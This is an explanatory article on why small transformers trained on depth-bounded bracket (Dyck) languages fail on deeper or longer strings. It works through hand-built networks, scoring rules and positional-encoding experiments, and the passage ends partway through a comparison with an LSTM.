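# How learned bracket matching fails on deeper and longer strings

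## Bracket languages, nesting depth and the two tests

A Dyck language, named after the mathematician Walther von Dyck, is the set of all strings of brackets in which every opening bracket has a closing bracket of its own type and no two pairs cross. With round and square brackets, `([])` belongs to the language and `([)]` does not, because its two pairs cross. Noam Chomsky and Marcel-Paul Schützenberger proved that every context-free language, the class that covers most programming-language syntax, can be derived from some Dyck language, so bracket strings serve as a simple model of nested structure in general. They also suit the study of neural networks because a short program can generate any number of strings and compute the right answer at every position, which lets a researcher compare a network's errors with those a proposed mechanism would make.

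The networks are very small transformers, often with only two layers, that share their architecture with current language models. After training on strings that nest no deeper than a fixed bound, such a network often closes nearly every bracket correctly on new strings of the same kind, but fails on strings that nest deeper or run longer. These failures are evidence about whether the network learned the bracket rule or something that agrees with the rule only on strings like those in training.

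### Depth and the stack

Take the string `([()][])`, which has eight symbols and two bracket types.

| Position i | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ( | [ | ( | ) | ] | [ | ] | ) |
| Depth d | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Still open | ( | ( [ | ( [ ( | ( [ | ( | ( [ | ( | none |
| Stack top | ( | [ | ( | [ | ( | [ | ( | none |

The nesting depth d after position i is the number of opening brackets up to that point minus the number of closing brackets. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2021) uses this formula, as does nearly all other work. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) defines depth the same way, but a table of sample strings in the paper labels each closing bracket with the depth of the pair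 it ends, so `()` gets 1 1 where the formula gives 1 0.

The fourth row of the table is a stack, a list that grows and shrinks only at its right-hand end. An opener is added to the end, and a closer removes the last opener. The stack top is the most recent opener not yet closed, and it determines the only closing bracket that may come next. After position 5, the stack top is the round opener at position 1, four symbols back, with a complete square pair in between. Depth is enough to locate the stack top, which is always the latest opener whose own depth equals the current depth. After position 7, for example, d is 1, and the latest opener at depth 1 is the one at position 1.

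With one bracket type, a counter is enough because all closers are alike. With k types, the reader must remember the waiting openers in order, and at depth d there are k to the power d possible stacks of them. If nesting is unlimited, so is the number of stacks, and no machine with a fixed amount of memory can tell them all apart. *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) therefore introduced Dyck-(k, D), the set of balanced strings over k bracket types with depth at most D. The paper uses m for the bound, and other papers set k and D as subscripts. The string above is in Dyck-(2, 3) but not in Dyck-(2, 2). Part of the motive was linguistic, since clauses in human sentences rarely nest more than three deep.

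The depth bound makes the number of stacks finite. Dyck-(2, 3) has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15, so a machine with 15 states can read a string of any length without error. Dyck-(20, 10), a common choice in experiments, has about eleven trillion, and 44 bits are enough to tell them apart. Hewitt and colleagues proved that any left-to-right reader needs at least about D log₂ k bits. Training data cannot cover every stack in a language this large. In Hewitt and colleagues' data for k = 32, twenty million symbols of training text included only 15% of the possible stacks, so a network that does well on fresh strings from such a language has not simply memorised a table.

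Limiting depth does not limit length, since a depth-1 string such as `()()()` can be extended forever. Length hardly matters for a machine with finitely many states, because a longer string only revisits states that the machine already handles. A transformer has no such guarantee. It keeps no running stack, so at every position it has to work out the top of the stack again from everything before it.

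### The parts of a transformer

A transformer turns each symbol into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a few layers. Most experiments put a start token, an extra symbol that isn't a bracket, before the first bracket. This gives attention a position to point to when no brackets are open.

Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions. Each position produces a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. The model scores the query at position i against the key at i and at each earlier position. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1 by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The output at i is the weighted average of the values. This attention is called "causal" because later positions get no weight, as prediction requires. Each set of queries, keys and values is a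 head, and a layer may have several.

A position's softmax weight depends on how many other positions there are. If the right position scores 5 points above every other, it gets 88% of the weight when there are 20 others and 7% when there are 2,000. If all scores are equal, the output is the mean of the values. Some theoretical work replaces softmax with hard attention, which uses only the highest-scoring position.

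The feed-forward layer is a small network that acts on each position's vector separately. Layer normalization rescales each position's vector to a standard size, which keeps roughly just the proportions between its entries. Attention and feed-forward layers usually each have a residual connection, which adds the layer's input to its output and so carries earlier information forward.

None of this depends much on order, which bracket matching requires, so positional encoding has to supply it. The original transformer design offered two forms: a separate learned vector for each position, or fixed sine and cosine values of different frequencies. Yao and colleagues proposed a single number that grows steadily with position i. Rotary encoding, common in current language models, instead rotates queries and keys by an angle that grows with position. Some networks have no positional encoding but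 can still extract a little order from causal attention, because later positions average over more symbols.

### Predicting the next bracket or judging the whole string

A network can be tested on a Dyck language in two ways. In recognition, a classifier reads a finished string and classifies it as in the language or not. In generation, a language model reads a prefix and gives a probability to each symbol that might come next. Under the definition that Yao and colleagues take from Hewitt and colleagues, a model generates a language if, for some threshold above zero, the language consists of exactly those strings in which every symbol's probability is above the threshold. A perfect predictor can therefore also be used for recognition, because it gives a very low probability to the first illegal symbol.

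Most of the experiments use prediction because a classifier needs examples of strings outside the language. According to *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), there is in general no recipe for a finite set of such examples that suffices. *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (2024) gives the need for these examples as one likely reason that most earlier work avoided training on pure recognition. The choice of examples matters a great deal for brackets because random bracket sequences mostly contain unequal numbers of openers and closers, so a classifier that only counted would reject nearly all of them without checking any pairs.

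Prediction also gives better evidence, because each error occurs at a particular closing bracket with a known depth, position and distance from its opening bracket. A classification error shows only that the model mislabeled the string.

Only part of the prediction task has a definite answer. After `([(` in Dyck-(2, 4), the next bracket may be an opener of either type or a closer, but a closer must be round. Hewitt and colleagues argued that the parts of the task other than predicting the closer's type, such as detecting an empty or full stack, need only a counter. Scores therefore nearly always concern closing brackets.

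### Deeper and longer

Depth generalization is accuracy on strings that nest more deeply than any in training, and length generalization is accuracy on strings longer than any in training. Strings of the same length can have different depths. For example, `((((()))))` and `()()()()()` both have ten symbols, but the first reaches depth 5 and the second only depth 1. In practice, deeper strings tend to be longer, because reaching depth d takes at least d opening and d closing brackets, and randomly generated strings need far more.

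The usual generator, from Hewitt and colleagues, either opens a bracket or ends the string when the stack is empty. At the maximum depth D it must close a bracket, and at depths in between it opens or closes one with equal probability. Ignoring the chance that the string ends early, going from an empty stack to depth D takes D² symbols on average, and returning takes another D². Hewitt and colleagues wanted the longest training strings to make this round trip at least three times in expectation, so that a network could not succeed with a shortcut such as remembering the first opener to close the last bracket. Three round trips take 6D² symbols. Yao and colleagues used the same method, with training lengths slightly above 6D².

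| Depth bound D | Shortest string that reaches D | Average symbols for three full trips | Training lengths up to | Test lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 54 | 84 | 85–168 |
| 5 | 10 | 150 | 180 | 181–360 |
| 10 | 20 | 600 | 700 | 701–1,400 |
| 15 | 30 | 1,350 | 1,620 | 1,621–3,240 |

A network trained on D = 15 has trained on strings about nineteen times as long as those used for D = 3, so comparing the two networks mixes the effects of depth and length. Depth tests have the same problem. A random climb takes about 100 symbols to reach depth 10 and about 400 to reach depth 20, so deeper test strings will also be longer unless the experimenter controls for length. Friedman and colleagues discard every string over 512 symbols, in both training and testing. This removes the worst of the problem, because the same length limit applies to both sets, but deeper strings still tend to be longer.

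Length is easier to test in isolation than depth, because the depth bound can stay fixed. *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization* (2026) trains on Dyck-(30, 5) strings of at most 40 symbols and tests at lengths up to 2,560 from the same random generator, with a separate test for strings with a different nesting pattern. However, with D = 5, climbing to the depth bound and back takes 50 symbols on average, more than the longest training string, so positions near the bound are rarer in training than in the test. Longer strings also permit longer gaps between an opener and its closer, and a network might fail because of the gap rather than the length or depth.

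*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) reports results on "OOD-length" and "OOD-depth" splits, where OOD means out-of-distribution, or drawn differently from the training data. The labels apply to the probes, small readout models that the researchers fitted to the transformer's internal vectors. The transformers themselves had already trained on strings up to depth 10 and length 512, so high accuracy on those splits is not depth or length generalization in the sense used here.

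### How to score a closing bracket

Yao and colleagues, again following Hewitt and colleagues, divide the probability the model gives to the correct closing bracket by the total it gives to all closing brackets. The model gets credit if this share is above 0.8. In an example from *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (Newman, Hewitt and colleagues, 2020), a model that puts 20% of its probability on closing brackets must put more than 16% on the correct one.

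Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, require less certainty but test harder brackets. They count a prediction as correct if the right closer ranks first among the closers, and they score only pairs whose opener is at least 10 positions before its closer. Friedman and colleagues use the same distance rule and also score the top-ranked closer.

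The distance rule removes many easy cases. In the coin-flip generator, a new opener is followed immediately by its own closer at least half the time, and a model could get all of those right by copying the type of the previous symbol. By a random-walk calculation, at least three in four closers come within nine positions of their opener. The distance rule excludes all of these, whereas Yao and colleagues include them in their score. These closers dominate the average because the score weights each distance by how often it occurs. Hewitt and colleagues had weighted every distance equally, which puts more emphasis on remote pairs. Yao and colleagues found that measure noisy where a distance occurred only once or twice, but they report similar findings with either weighting.

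The two rules can give the same model very different scores. A model that always put 0.79 of its closing-bracket probability on the right type would score 0% under the threshold rule and 100% under the top-rank rule. On the same set of brackets, the threshold score can never be higher than the top-rank score, because a share above 0.8 is always the largest.

With k bracket types, chance level is 1/k, the accuracy of a model that knows a closer is due and picks its type at random. That is 50% for two types, 12.5% for eight and 5% for twenty. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the closers scores zero under the threshold, because no closer gets more than half. A score near zero there may therefore reflect uncertainty rather than systematic error. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) corrects for chance in most of its tasks with the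 formula (a − b)/(1 − b), where a is the accuracy and b the chance level. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0% with two types and 47% with twenty.

The measure for Dyck strings is stricter, with no correction, and requires the whole answer to be right. This score falls as strings get longer even if the model doesn't change. A model with an independent 1% chance of error at each symbol would get 72% of 32-symbol strings entirely right, but only 8% of 256-symbol strings.

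## Hand-built networks and how each should fail

Researchers can calculate how a hand-built network should fail because they know its mechanism, whereas they have to infer a trained network's mechanism from its behaviour. Yao and colleagues wrote out two hand-built networks to prove that transformers can handle Dyck-(k, D). One cancels matched pairs from the inside out, and the other counts depth and uses the count to find the top of the stack. The proofs cover strings within the depth bound D, but putting larger depths and lengths into the same formulas shows where each network breaks and which brackets it gets wrong.

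### Cancelling pairs from the inside out

The cancelling network has D + 1 layers and classifies whole strings. Each position stores its bracket type, a bit for opener or closer, its place in the string as the fraction i/n, and a match bit and an error bit that both start at 0.

Each of the first D layers has three heads. One copies the position's own vector, and the other two fetch the nearest unmatched brackets to the left and right. The left head gives position j the score j/n − m, where m is the match bit at j. Matched brackets score below zero and unmatched ones above zero, with later ones scoring higher, so hard attention picks the nearest unmatched bracket. The right head does the same in the other direction with the score 1 − j/n − m.

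The feed-forward layer then compares an opener with its right-hand neighbour and a closer with its left-hand neighbour. If the two are an opener and a closer of the same type, the match bit becomes 1. If they are an opener and a closer of different types, the error bit becomes 1. Two openers or two closers change nothing. On the string `([()][])`, three layers clear everything:

| After layer | Brackets still unmatched |
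|---|---|
| 0 | `([()][])` |
| 1 | `([])` |
| 2 | `()` |
| 3 | none |

In layer 2, for example, the square closer at position 5 has four brackets to its left. Their scores are 0.125, 0.25, −0.625 and −0.5, so the head picks position 2, which holds the matching opener. The last layer gives every unmatched or faulty bracket a score of at least 1 and every cleanly matched one a score of 0. The final position copies the bits of the highest-scoring bracket, and the network accepts the string only if those bits show a clean match.

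Each cancelling layer removes one level of nesting everywhere in the string at once. A thousand copies of `()` side by side need one such layer, and eleven nested pairs need eleven. With ten cancelling layers and hard attention, the network accepts every balanced string up to depth 10 and rejects every deeper one, whatever the length. Rejecting the deeper strings is correct for Dyck-(k, 10), and is a failure only if the aim was to test whether brackets balance at any depth.

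The network fails on the outermost brackets. On a string of fourteen openers followed by their fourteen closers, ten layers cancel the ten innermost pairs and leave the outer four. Yao and colleagues also adapt the network to predict the next bracket, using D layers and an extra token at the end of the prefix that searches leftwards for the stack top. On the same string, the ten-layer version would get the first ten closers right and miss the last four, because some closed pairs would still lie uncancelled between the extra token and the opener it needs. Failure depends on how many levels the pair encloses rather than on depth at the current position, so a closer at depth 1 can fail while one at depth 14 succeeds.

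This network needs attention in both directions, because an opener can only set its match bit by reading a closer that comes later. A standard language model has causal attention, so it cannot run the network as written. This limits how well the network describes trained ones.

The other limit is hard attention. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of hand-built transformer parts, includes a rule for approximating hard attention with softmax. If the best score leads every other score by at least ln(8n), a lookup of a 0 or 1 is off by at most a quarter in strings up to length n. The required lead grows only from 8.6 at length 700 to 9.3 at length 1,400. But neighbouring positions differ in score by just 1/n, so the network has to multiply its scores by about 6,000 at length 700 and 13,000 at length 1,400. Yao and colleagues give the same order of growth,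 n log(nD).

A trained network has one fixed multiplier. If it is 6,000, then in a run of 1,400 unmatched openers, the second-nearest opener gets about 1% as much weight as the nearest, which does little harm. At length 7,000 it gets 42% as much, and the head mostly returns a blend of several brackets. A softmax copy of the cancelling network would therefore have a sharp limit in depth and a slow decline with length.

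### Counting depth with an average

The counting network needs only two layers for any D and uses causal attention, so a language model can run it. It stores on the order of log k numbers at each position. Hewitt and colleagues' minimum of D log₂ k bits does not apply, because a transformer can attend to any earlier symbol.

The first layer has a uniform head. All its scores are equal, and its value is +1 at an opener and −1 at a closer. Its output at position i is therefore d/i, the averaged depth signal. It contains the depth, but in a form that shrinks as the string grows:

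| Position i | Gap between neighbouring depths (1/i) | Signal at depth 5 | Signal at depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 700 | 0.0014 | 0.0071 | 0.0143 |
| 1,400 | 0.0007 | 0.0036 | 0.0071 |

This shrinking of the signal and of the gaps between its values is called dilution. It also makes the signal ambiguous, since a value of 0.0071 means depth 5 at position 700 and depth 10 at position 1,400.

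A feed-forward layer that compares d/i (depth divided by position) with fixed thresholds can identify depth correctly only near the position each threshold was set for. To separate depth 4 from depth 5 at position 700, the threshold should be halfway between the two signals, at 4.5/700, or 0.0064. At position 1,400 the same threshold corresponds to depth 9, so depths 5 to 8 look like 4 or less. At position 20 even depth 1 gives 0.05, far above the threshold, so every non-empty stack looks like depth 5 or more.

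Detecting an empty stack has the same problem. Yang and colleagues point out that the smallest nonzero value of d/i is 1/i, and that a feed-forward layer can only approximate a step, with an output that rises from 0 to 1 over a fixed width. A step of width 1/700 gives 1 for depth 1 at position 700, but 0.5 at position 1,400 and 0.25 at 2,800. Only the sign of d/i is reliable at every length, because dividing by i doesn't change the sign of d.

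### Dividing out the position

The repair uses a second number, 1/i. Another head can supply it by averaging a value that is 1 at the start token and 0 everywhere else, or a positional encoding can contain it directly. From d/i and 1/i, a linear step computes the pair

(d/i, (D + 2 − d)/i).

Both entries contain the same factor 1/i. Layer normalization divides them by their joint length, which contains that factor too, so it cancels. What remains is a point on the unit circle at the angle

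θ(d) = arctan(d / (D + 2 − d)),

which depends on the depth and not on the position.

For D = 10 and d = 5, the pair is (0.0071, 0.0100) at position 700 and (0.0036, 0.0050) at position 1,400. Dividing each pair by its vector length gives (0.58, 0.81) at both positions, which is an angle of 35.5°, so the same threshold on the angle works at every position.

Layer normalization also subtracts the mean, which would distort the pair. The construction avoids this by normalizing the four numbers −a, −b, a and b, where a and b are the pair's entries. Their mean is zero, so only the rescaling has an effect. A ReLU, the common feed-forward operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, then removes −a and −b.

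The cancellation works because the linear step sets every other entry of the vector to zero before the normalization, and a residual connection restores them afterwards. Ordinary layer normalization acts on the whole vector. If the bracket type were still there as a feature of size 1, the vector's length would be almost exactly 1, and dividing by it would leave the 0.0071 almost unchanged. Yang and colleagues make a similar point about normalizing only selected entries. Dilution can therefore still occur in a trained network with layer normalization, depending on what else its vectors contain.

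In practice, layer normalization also adds a small constant to the variance before dividing, for numerical stability, but the construction assumes that constant is zero. With a common software default of 0.00001, the code computed from the four numbers above for D = 10 and d = 5 keeps its angle, but its length falls to 0.94 at position 700, 0.81 at position 1,400 and 0.57 at position 2,800. Codes from earlier positions are therefore longer, which favors them in a dot product. Suppose the current depth is 10 near position 1,400, the true stack top is at position 1,300, and an opener at depth 9 sits at position 300. The dot product is proportional to about 0.87 for the right opener and 0.98 for the wrong one. A larger factor in front of the normalization would postpone this error to longer strings, but no fixed factor removes it.

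Experiments support the idea that normalizing after an average helps on long strings. In *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention*, Zsámboki, Levi and colleagues (2025) first studied a one-layer network with uniform attention that must list the symbols that have not yet appeared. They proved that if the network separates right from wrong answers by a margin C at lengths 1 and 2, and meets a balance condition, the margin at length s is 2C/s, which is dilution in a simpler setting.

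The researchers then trained 100 two-layer transformers with rotary encoding on Dyck-(8, 10), at lengths up to 700, with normalization in four different places. The networks that normalized after attention did better on longer strings. This fits the dilution account, but the score measured the whole distribution over next symbols, not just closing brackets, and they did not check whether normalization restored d/i.

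### Finding the opener at the same depth

The second layer of the counting network has a depth-matching head. Write c for the two-number code at a position, (cos θ(d), sin θ(d)), and o for the bit that is 1 at an opener and 0 at a closer. The score that position i gives to position j is

score(i, j) = 20D² (cᵢ · cⱼ) + j/n + 2oⱼ.

The dot product of two codes is 1 when the depths are equal and less than 1 − 1/(10D²) when they differ. The factor 20D² makes this gap a penalty of more than 2 points. An opener gets a bonus of 2 points, and j/n adds at most 1 point, with more for later positions. An opener at the current depth therefore scores 20D² + 2 + j/n, and any other position scores at most 20D² + 1. Hard attention picks the latest opener at the current depth, which is the top of the stack. When the stack is empty, it picks the start token, which counts as an opener at depth 0. The head copies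 the bracket type from the chosen position, and the last feed-forward layer permits the matching closer.

The scores of two openers at the same depth differ only in the j/n term. The openers are at least two positions apart, because the first must close before the second opens, so their scores can differ by as little as 2/n. A softmax version therefore needs a large multiplier, though only half as large as the cancelling network's. As strings get longer, its errors would occur mainly in flat stretches such as `()[]()`, where the competing openers are close together.

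### Past the depth bound

With D = 10 the angle formula is arctan(d / (12 − d)), and the codes near the bound are as follows.

| Depth d | Angle before the ReLU | Code after the ReLU (cos, sin) | Turn from the previous depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 71.6° | (0.316, 0.949) | 8.1° |
| 10 | 78.7° | (0.196, 0.981) | 7.1° |
| 11 | 84.8° | (0.091, 0.996) | 6.1° |
| 12 | 90.0° | (0, 1) | 5.2° |
| 13 | 94.4° | (0, 0.997) | 0° |

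The angles get closer together as depth rises, but this does not cause the network to fail. Depths 0 and 1 are also 5.2° apart, and the network separates them easily. At that angle the dot product is 0.9959, so after multiplication by 2,000 the wrong depth scores 8 points lower than the correct one.

The construction breaks beyond depth 12 because of the ReLU. At those depths the second entry of the pair, 12 − d, is negative, so the cosine is negative too, and the ReLU sets it to zero, leaving only the sine. The codes for depths 12 and up therefore all point straight up and differ only in length, which is 1 at depth 12, 0.997 at 13, 0.990 at 14 and 0.93 at 20. The slot for the cosine's negative copy still holds the cosine's magnitude, but the construction's last step does not read that slot.

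Depth 12 has the longest of these codes, so its opener scores highest in every comparison among them. At depth 13, the dot product gives 1,988 points to the latest opener at depth 13 and 1,994 to the latest opener at depth 12. The position term adds at most 1 point, so it cannot reverse the order. At any depth above 12, the head returns the twelfth opener on the stack instead of the top one. The network is right up to depth 12, two levels past its bound. Beyond that, it is right only when the two brackets share a type, which happens one time in eight with eight types. Its wrong answers would also have high confidence, so the threshold rule and the top-rank rule would both give about 12.5% accuracy.

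The failure would look different if another normalization made all codes equally long before the second layer. Depths from 12 on would then tie, and the position term would pick the latest opener at any of those depths. That opener is the right one whenever a closer comes immediately after its opener, which happens at least half the time in strings from the coin-flip generator. With eight types, accuracy on these deep closers would be at least 56%. The average alone could be mistaken for partial success at depth generalization, even though the head could not tell these depths apart. Scoring closers by distance would reveal the failure, because accuracy would be perfect at distance 1 and near chance at all longer distances.

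Yao and colleagues clip depth explicitly in a three-layer version for recognition, which gives all depths of D + 1 or more the same code. The network marks any position with that code as an error, so it rejects deep strings as sharply as the cancelling network does.

The number 12 comes from the designers' choice of D + 2. A trained network that learned the same method could use any constant M large enough for the training depths, and its codes would merge from depth M on. A sudden drop at depth 15 would therefore fit this mechanism as well as one at depth 13.

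Yang and colleagues describe a code that removes the constant by normalizing the pair (x/i, 1/i), which for depth gives the angle arctan(d). This code has no maximum depth, but the angles crowd together severely as depth grows. Depths 10 and 11 are 0.5° apart, and a multiplier of 2,000 leaves their scores only 0.08 points apart. In a string of 700 symbols, j/n outweighs that difference once a rival opener is 57 positions later than the true stack top. Between depths 20 and 21, four positions are enough. A network with this code and a fixed multiplier would become gradually less accurate with depth, failing first on closers far from their openers.

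Yao and colleagues also extend their network to unlimited depth by replacing D with the string length n in the angle formula and supplying n as an input. The difference between neighbouring codes can then be as small as about 1/n², and they doubt that training would find this solution.

### Precision and width

All of these designs need numbers precise enough to tell positions apart. Yao and colleagues proved that, with hard attention, no network with a fixed number of layers and heads can recognize Dyck-(k, 2) at length n if the number of bits per value grows more slowly than log n. The result holds even though nesting is limited to depth 2, so deep nesting is not the cause.

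The proof fills in a few matched brackets so that every head attends only to them. A fixed-size vector with p bits per entry can take only a limited number of values, so the number of filled-in brackets needed grows like 2^(cp) for some constant c. If p grows more slowly than log n, where n is the string length, these brackets make up less than 1% of a long enough string. An error elsewhere then has no effect on the output.

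This requirement is easy to meet at the lengths used in most experiments. Telling 700 positions apart takes 10 bits, and 1,400 positions take 11. Values of i/n in 16-bit floating point start to coincide once n passes 2,048, but in 32-bit they stay distinct until n reaches about 16 million. If a trained network fails at length 1,400 in 32-bit arithmetic, this bound does not explain the failure.

Softmax networks with no positional encoding face a stricter limit. Li and Cotterell (2026) proved in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* that such networks, if they compute with a fixed number of bits, cannot recognize balanced strings of one bracket type with depth at most 2. Adding heads that read only the last few symbols does not help.

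A long run of `()()()` sits either at the outer level or inside another pair, depending on whether `((` or `))` came last. These networks can detect that both have occurred, but in general not which was more recent. In the counting network, the two cases differ by 1/i in the averaged signal, and fixed precision eventually rounds that difference away.

Li and Cotterell also trained networks on this language at lengths up to 40 and tested them at lengths 41 to 500. None stayed perfect over the whole range, though for depth 1, networks that mixed ordinary heads with local heads, which attend only to the previous symbol, did stay perfect, as the theory predicts. Sinusoidal and rotary encodings did not make up for missing local heads and often lowered the scores.

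Network size matters as well. Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues (2024), in *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures*, proved that a single layer is not enough unless it widens with the string. For a one-layer recognizer of Dyck-(2, 2) at length N, with p bits per number,

width × heads ≥ (N − 1) / (3(p + log N)).

In the proof, one person holds the symbols at odd positions and another holds those at even positions. In a string such as `()[]()`, one has all the openers and the other all the closers, so they must compare every type to know whether the string is balanced. With depth 2 allowed, they have to exchange at least N − 1 bits. But they can compute the output of a one-layer transformer together by exchanging only 3 × width × heads × (p + log N) bits, since each head adds up contributions from separate positions. If the network is so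 narrow that this number is less than N − 1, it cannot give the right answer for every string.

In their experiments on this language, a one-layer transformer of width 256 was nearly perfect up to length 100 but struggled on longer strings, while a two-layer transformer of width 64 was nearly perfect up to length 400. The theorem does not explain that gap by itself. With 32-bit numbers, it requires the width times the number of heads to be at least only 11 at length 1,400, and it does not rule out a single head of width 256 until about 36,000 symbols. The one-layer network's trouble past length 100 is more likely due to a failure to learn a solution than to the lack of one at that size. The theorem also covers only one-layer networks, and the counting network shows that two layers can avoid the limit.

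### Predicted failures side by side

A network might instead memorise a lookup, storing an unrelated code for each depth in its training data or using different heads for different depths. Up to depth 10 it would be indistinguishable from the counting network. At depth 11 the counting network's formula still produces a new code, and the depth-matching head still finds the right opener, but the lookup has nothing stored. Scoring each of the first few depths past the training bound separately is therefore more informative than averaging over all deeper strings.

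Other solutions exist, including networks with uniform attention in both layers, so the table covers only the designs worked out here.

| Design | Deeper strings | Longer strings | Closing brackets that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling network with D cancelling layers | Sudden failure at depth D + 1 | No failure with hard attention, slow decline with a fixed softmax multiplier | Outer pairs that enclose D or more levels |
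| Counting network as written | Correct to depth D + 2, then chance level | Slow decline with a fixed softmax multiplier, faster if the normalization constant matters | Those deeper than D + 2 |
| Counting network with the code arctan(d) | Gradual decline | Slow decline with a fixed softmax multiplier | Deep ones far from their openers first |
| Fixed thresholds on d/i, with no normalization | Depths above the top threshold merge | Failure soon after the training lengths, with depth read as too small | Those at late positions, even at familiar depths |
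| Lookup memorised per depth | Sudden failure at the first unseen depth | Depends on how the network computes depth | All those at unseen depths, near or far from their openers |

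## Trained to length 700, tested to 1,400: three positional encodings

The counting network proves that a two-layer transformer can handle Dyck-(k, D), but training could produce a different solution. Yao and colleagues therefore trained transformers with three different positional encodings on Dyck-(8, 10) and tested them on strings up to twice as long as those in training. All three kinds were almost equally accurate at the training lengths, but only one stayed accurate on longer strings.

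### The experiment

The training set held two million symbols in strings of up to 700. The validation set held 200,000 symbols in strings of the same lengths, and the test set held one million in strings of 701 to 1,400. Each network had 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10 layers, with one causal attention head per layer and a vector of 30 numbers at each position. Yao and colleagues used a single head because more heads hurt accuracy. They also switched off dropout, which randomly zeroes parts of a network during training, because it hurt accuracy badly. They tried two learning rates, kept the one with the better validation score, and averaged three runs. They scored closing brackets by the 0.8 threshold rule.

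The three encodings were learned vectors, sine and cosine values, and a single number, i/6000 at position i. The first two were added to the bracket's vector, so position and bracket identity shared the same 30 dimensions, while the single number had its own dimension.

Networks with two or more layers reached near-perfect validation accuracy with all three encodings. On the test set, only those with the scalar encoding stayed near-perfect, even among ten-layer networks. The cancelling network can't explain the two-layer networks' success, because it needs one layer per level of nesting, which would be ten here.

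### Why two of the encodings break

| Encoding | At position 700 | At position 1,400 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned vectors | A trained vector | The random vector from before training |
| Sine and cosine, the pair that repeats every 2,916 positions | (1.00, 0.06) | (0.13, −0.99) |
| Scalar i/6000 | 0.117 | 0.233 |

The learned encoding is a table with one row per position. Training changes a row only if some training string is long enough to use it. No training string was longer than 700, so the rows from 701 on kept their random starting values. The network adds these values to the bracket's vector, so they can disturb all the information at that position, including whether the bracket is an opener or a closer. The counting network's first layer must also give all earlier symbols equal attention scores, and a random vector in a query or key makes the scores unequal, which distorts the depth count.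 The errors should begin abruptly at position 701.

The sine and cosine values need no training, so they can be computed at any position, but some of them fall outside the range that occurred in training. The 30 numbers at each position form 15 sine–cosine pairs. In the standard formula, the fastest pair repeats about every 6 positions and the slowest about every 34,000. Eight of the pairs complete at least one cycle within 700 positions, so their later values are repeats. The other seven take longer than 700 positions to complete a cycle, so some of their later values did not occur in training.

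The sine and cosine pair that repeats every 2,916 positions can mislead a network on longer strings. The sine rises from 0 to almost 1 over the first 700 positions, so throughout training a larger value means a later position. A head could use that to pick the latest opener at the current depth. But the sine peaks at position 729 and then falls, and by position 1,400 it is back to the value it had at position 58. Past the peak, the same head would rank recent openers below older ones. The cosine also changes sign, from positive at every training position to negative at every tested position after 729.

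The dot product of two sine–cosine encodings depends only on the distance between the positions, so a head that compared positions this way would work the same at position 1,300 as at 600, except for distances longer than any in training. The failure therefore shows that training did not find this solution.

Yao and colleagues gave essentially the same explanation, that the network had never learned the position vectors past 700 and had never been trained on the sine and cosine values there. They concluded that long, order-sensitive strings need a positional encoding that is both systematic and separate from the bracket's own vector. The experiment does not show which of these two properties matters, because the scalar has both and neither of the other encodings was separate in the form tested. Testing sine and cosine values in their own slots, or a scalar added to the bracket vector, would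 have distinguished the effects of the two properties.

### Why the scalar carries over

On long strings, the scalar also takes values from 0.117 to 0.233, which are outside the training range. Suppose a head adds b × j/6000 to the score of position j, for some fixed b. Softmax ignores any constant added to all the scores, so this term affects the weights only through the distance between candidates. If two openers are g positions apart and otherwise score the same, the later one gets e^(bg/6000) times as much weight, whether the pair is near position 600 or near position 1,300. Doubling the string adds candidates, but they are far back and get very little weight.

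The counting network uses i/n, so its head needs a larger multiplier for longer strings. With the fixed denominator in i/6000, the same multiplier works at every length. A left-to-right predictor also couldn't use i/n without being given the final length in advance.

The multiplier b must still be large, about 13,800, for an opener to get 100 times the weight of a rival two positions earlier. Yao and colleagues measured accuracy but did not inspect the trained heads, so it is unclear whether the networks learned such a multiplier, first amplified the scalar in a feed-forward layer, or found the stack top in some other way.

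The scalar did slightly worse on ordinary English. Yao and colleagues trained two copies of RoBERTa, a language model that fills in hidden words, on Wikipedia text from WikiText-103. After 150 passes through the data, the validation loss was 1.55 with the scalar and 1.31 with learned vectors. The average probability (a geometric mean) given to the correct word was therefore 21% with the scalar and 27% with learned vectors. The loss with learned vectors dropped suddenly after 20 to 30 passes, while the loss with the scalar declined gradually. GPT-2 models, which predict the next word, also had slightly higher loss with the scalar. The researchers did not explain the gap. The comparison does not show how the two encodings compare on longer text, which is where the scalar helped with brackets.

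### Sixteen languages and a recurrent network

To see whether the result depended on Dyck-(8, 10), Yao and colleagues repeated the test with 2, 8, 32 and 128 bracket types and depth bounds of 3, 5, 10 and 15. In all sixteen languages, the test strings ran up to about twice the training length, and the longest had 3,240 symbols, where the scalar is 0.54. For each language they tried three widths (10, 30 and 50) and two learning rates, ran each setting twice, and reported the best result. Two-layer transformers with the scalar scored above 99.9% on validation strings and above 94% on longer ones in every language. Five-layer networks did about as well.

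The comparison was a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which reads one symbol at a time and updates a fixed-size list of numbers. It has no positional encoding to break. Its limit is memory, because that list must hold the whole stack, which takes at least about D log₂ k bits:

| Bracket types k | D = 3 | D = 5 | D = 10 | D = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| 8 | 9 | 15 | 30 | 45 |
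| 32 | 15 | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| 128 | 21 | 35 | 70 | 105 |

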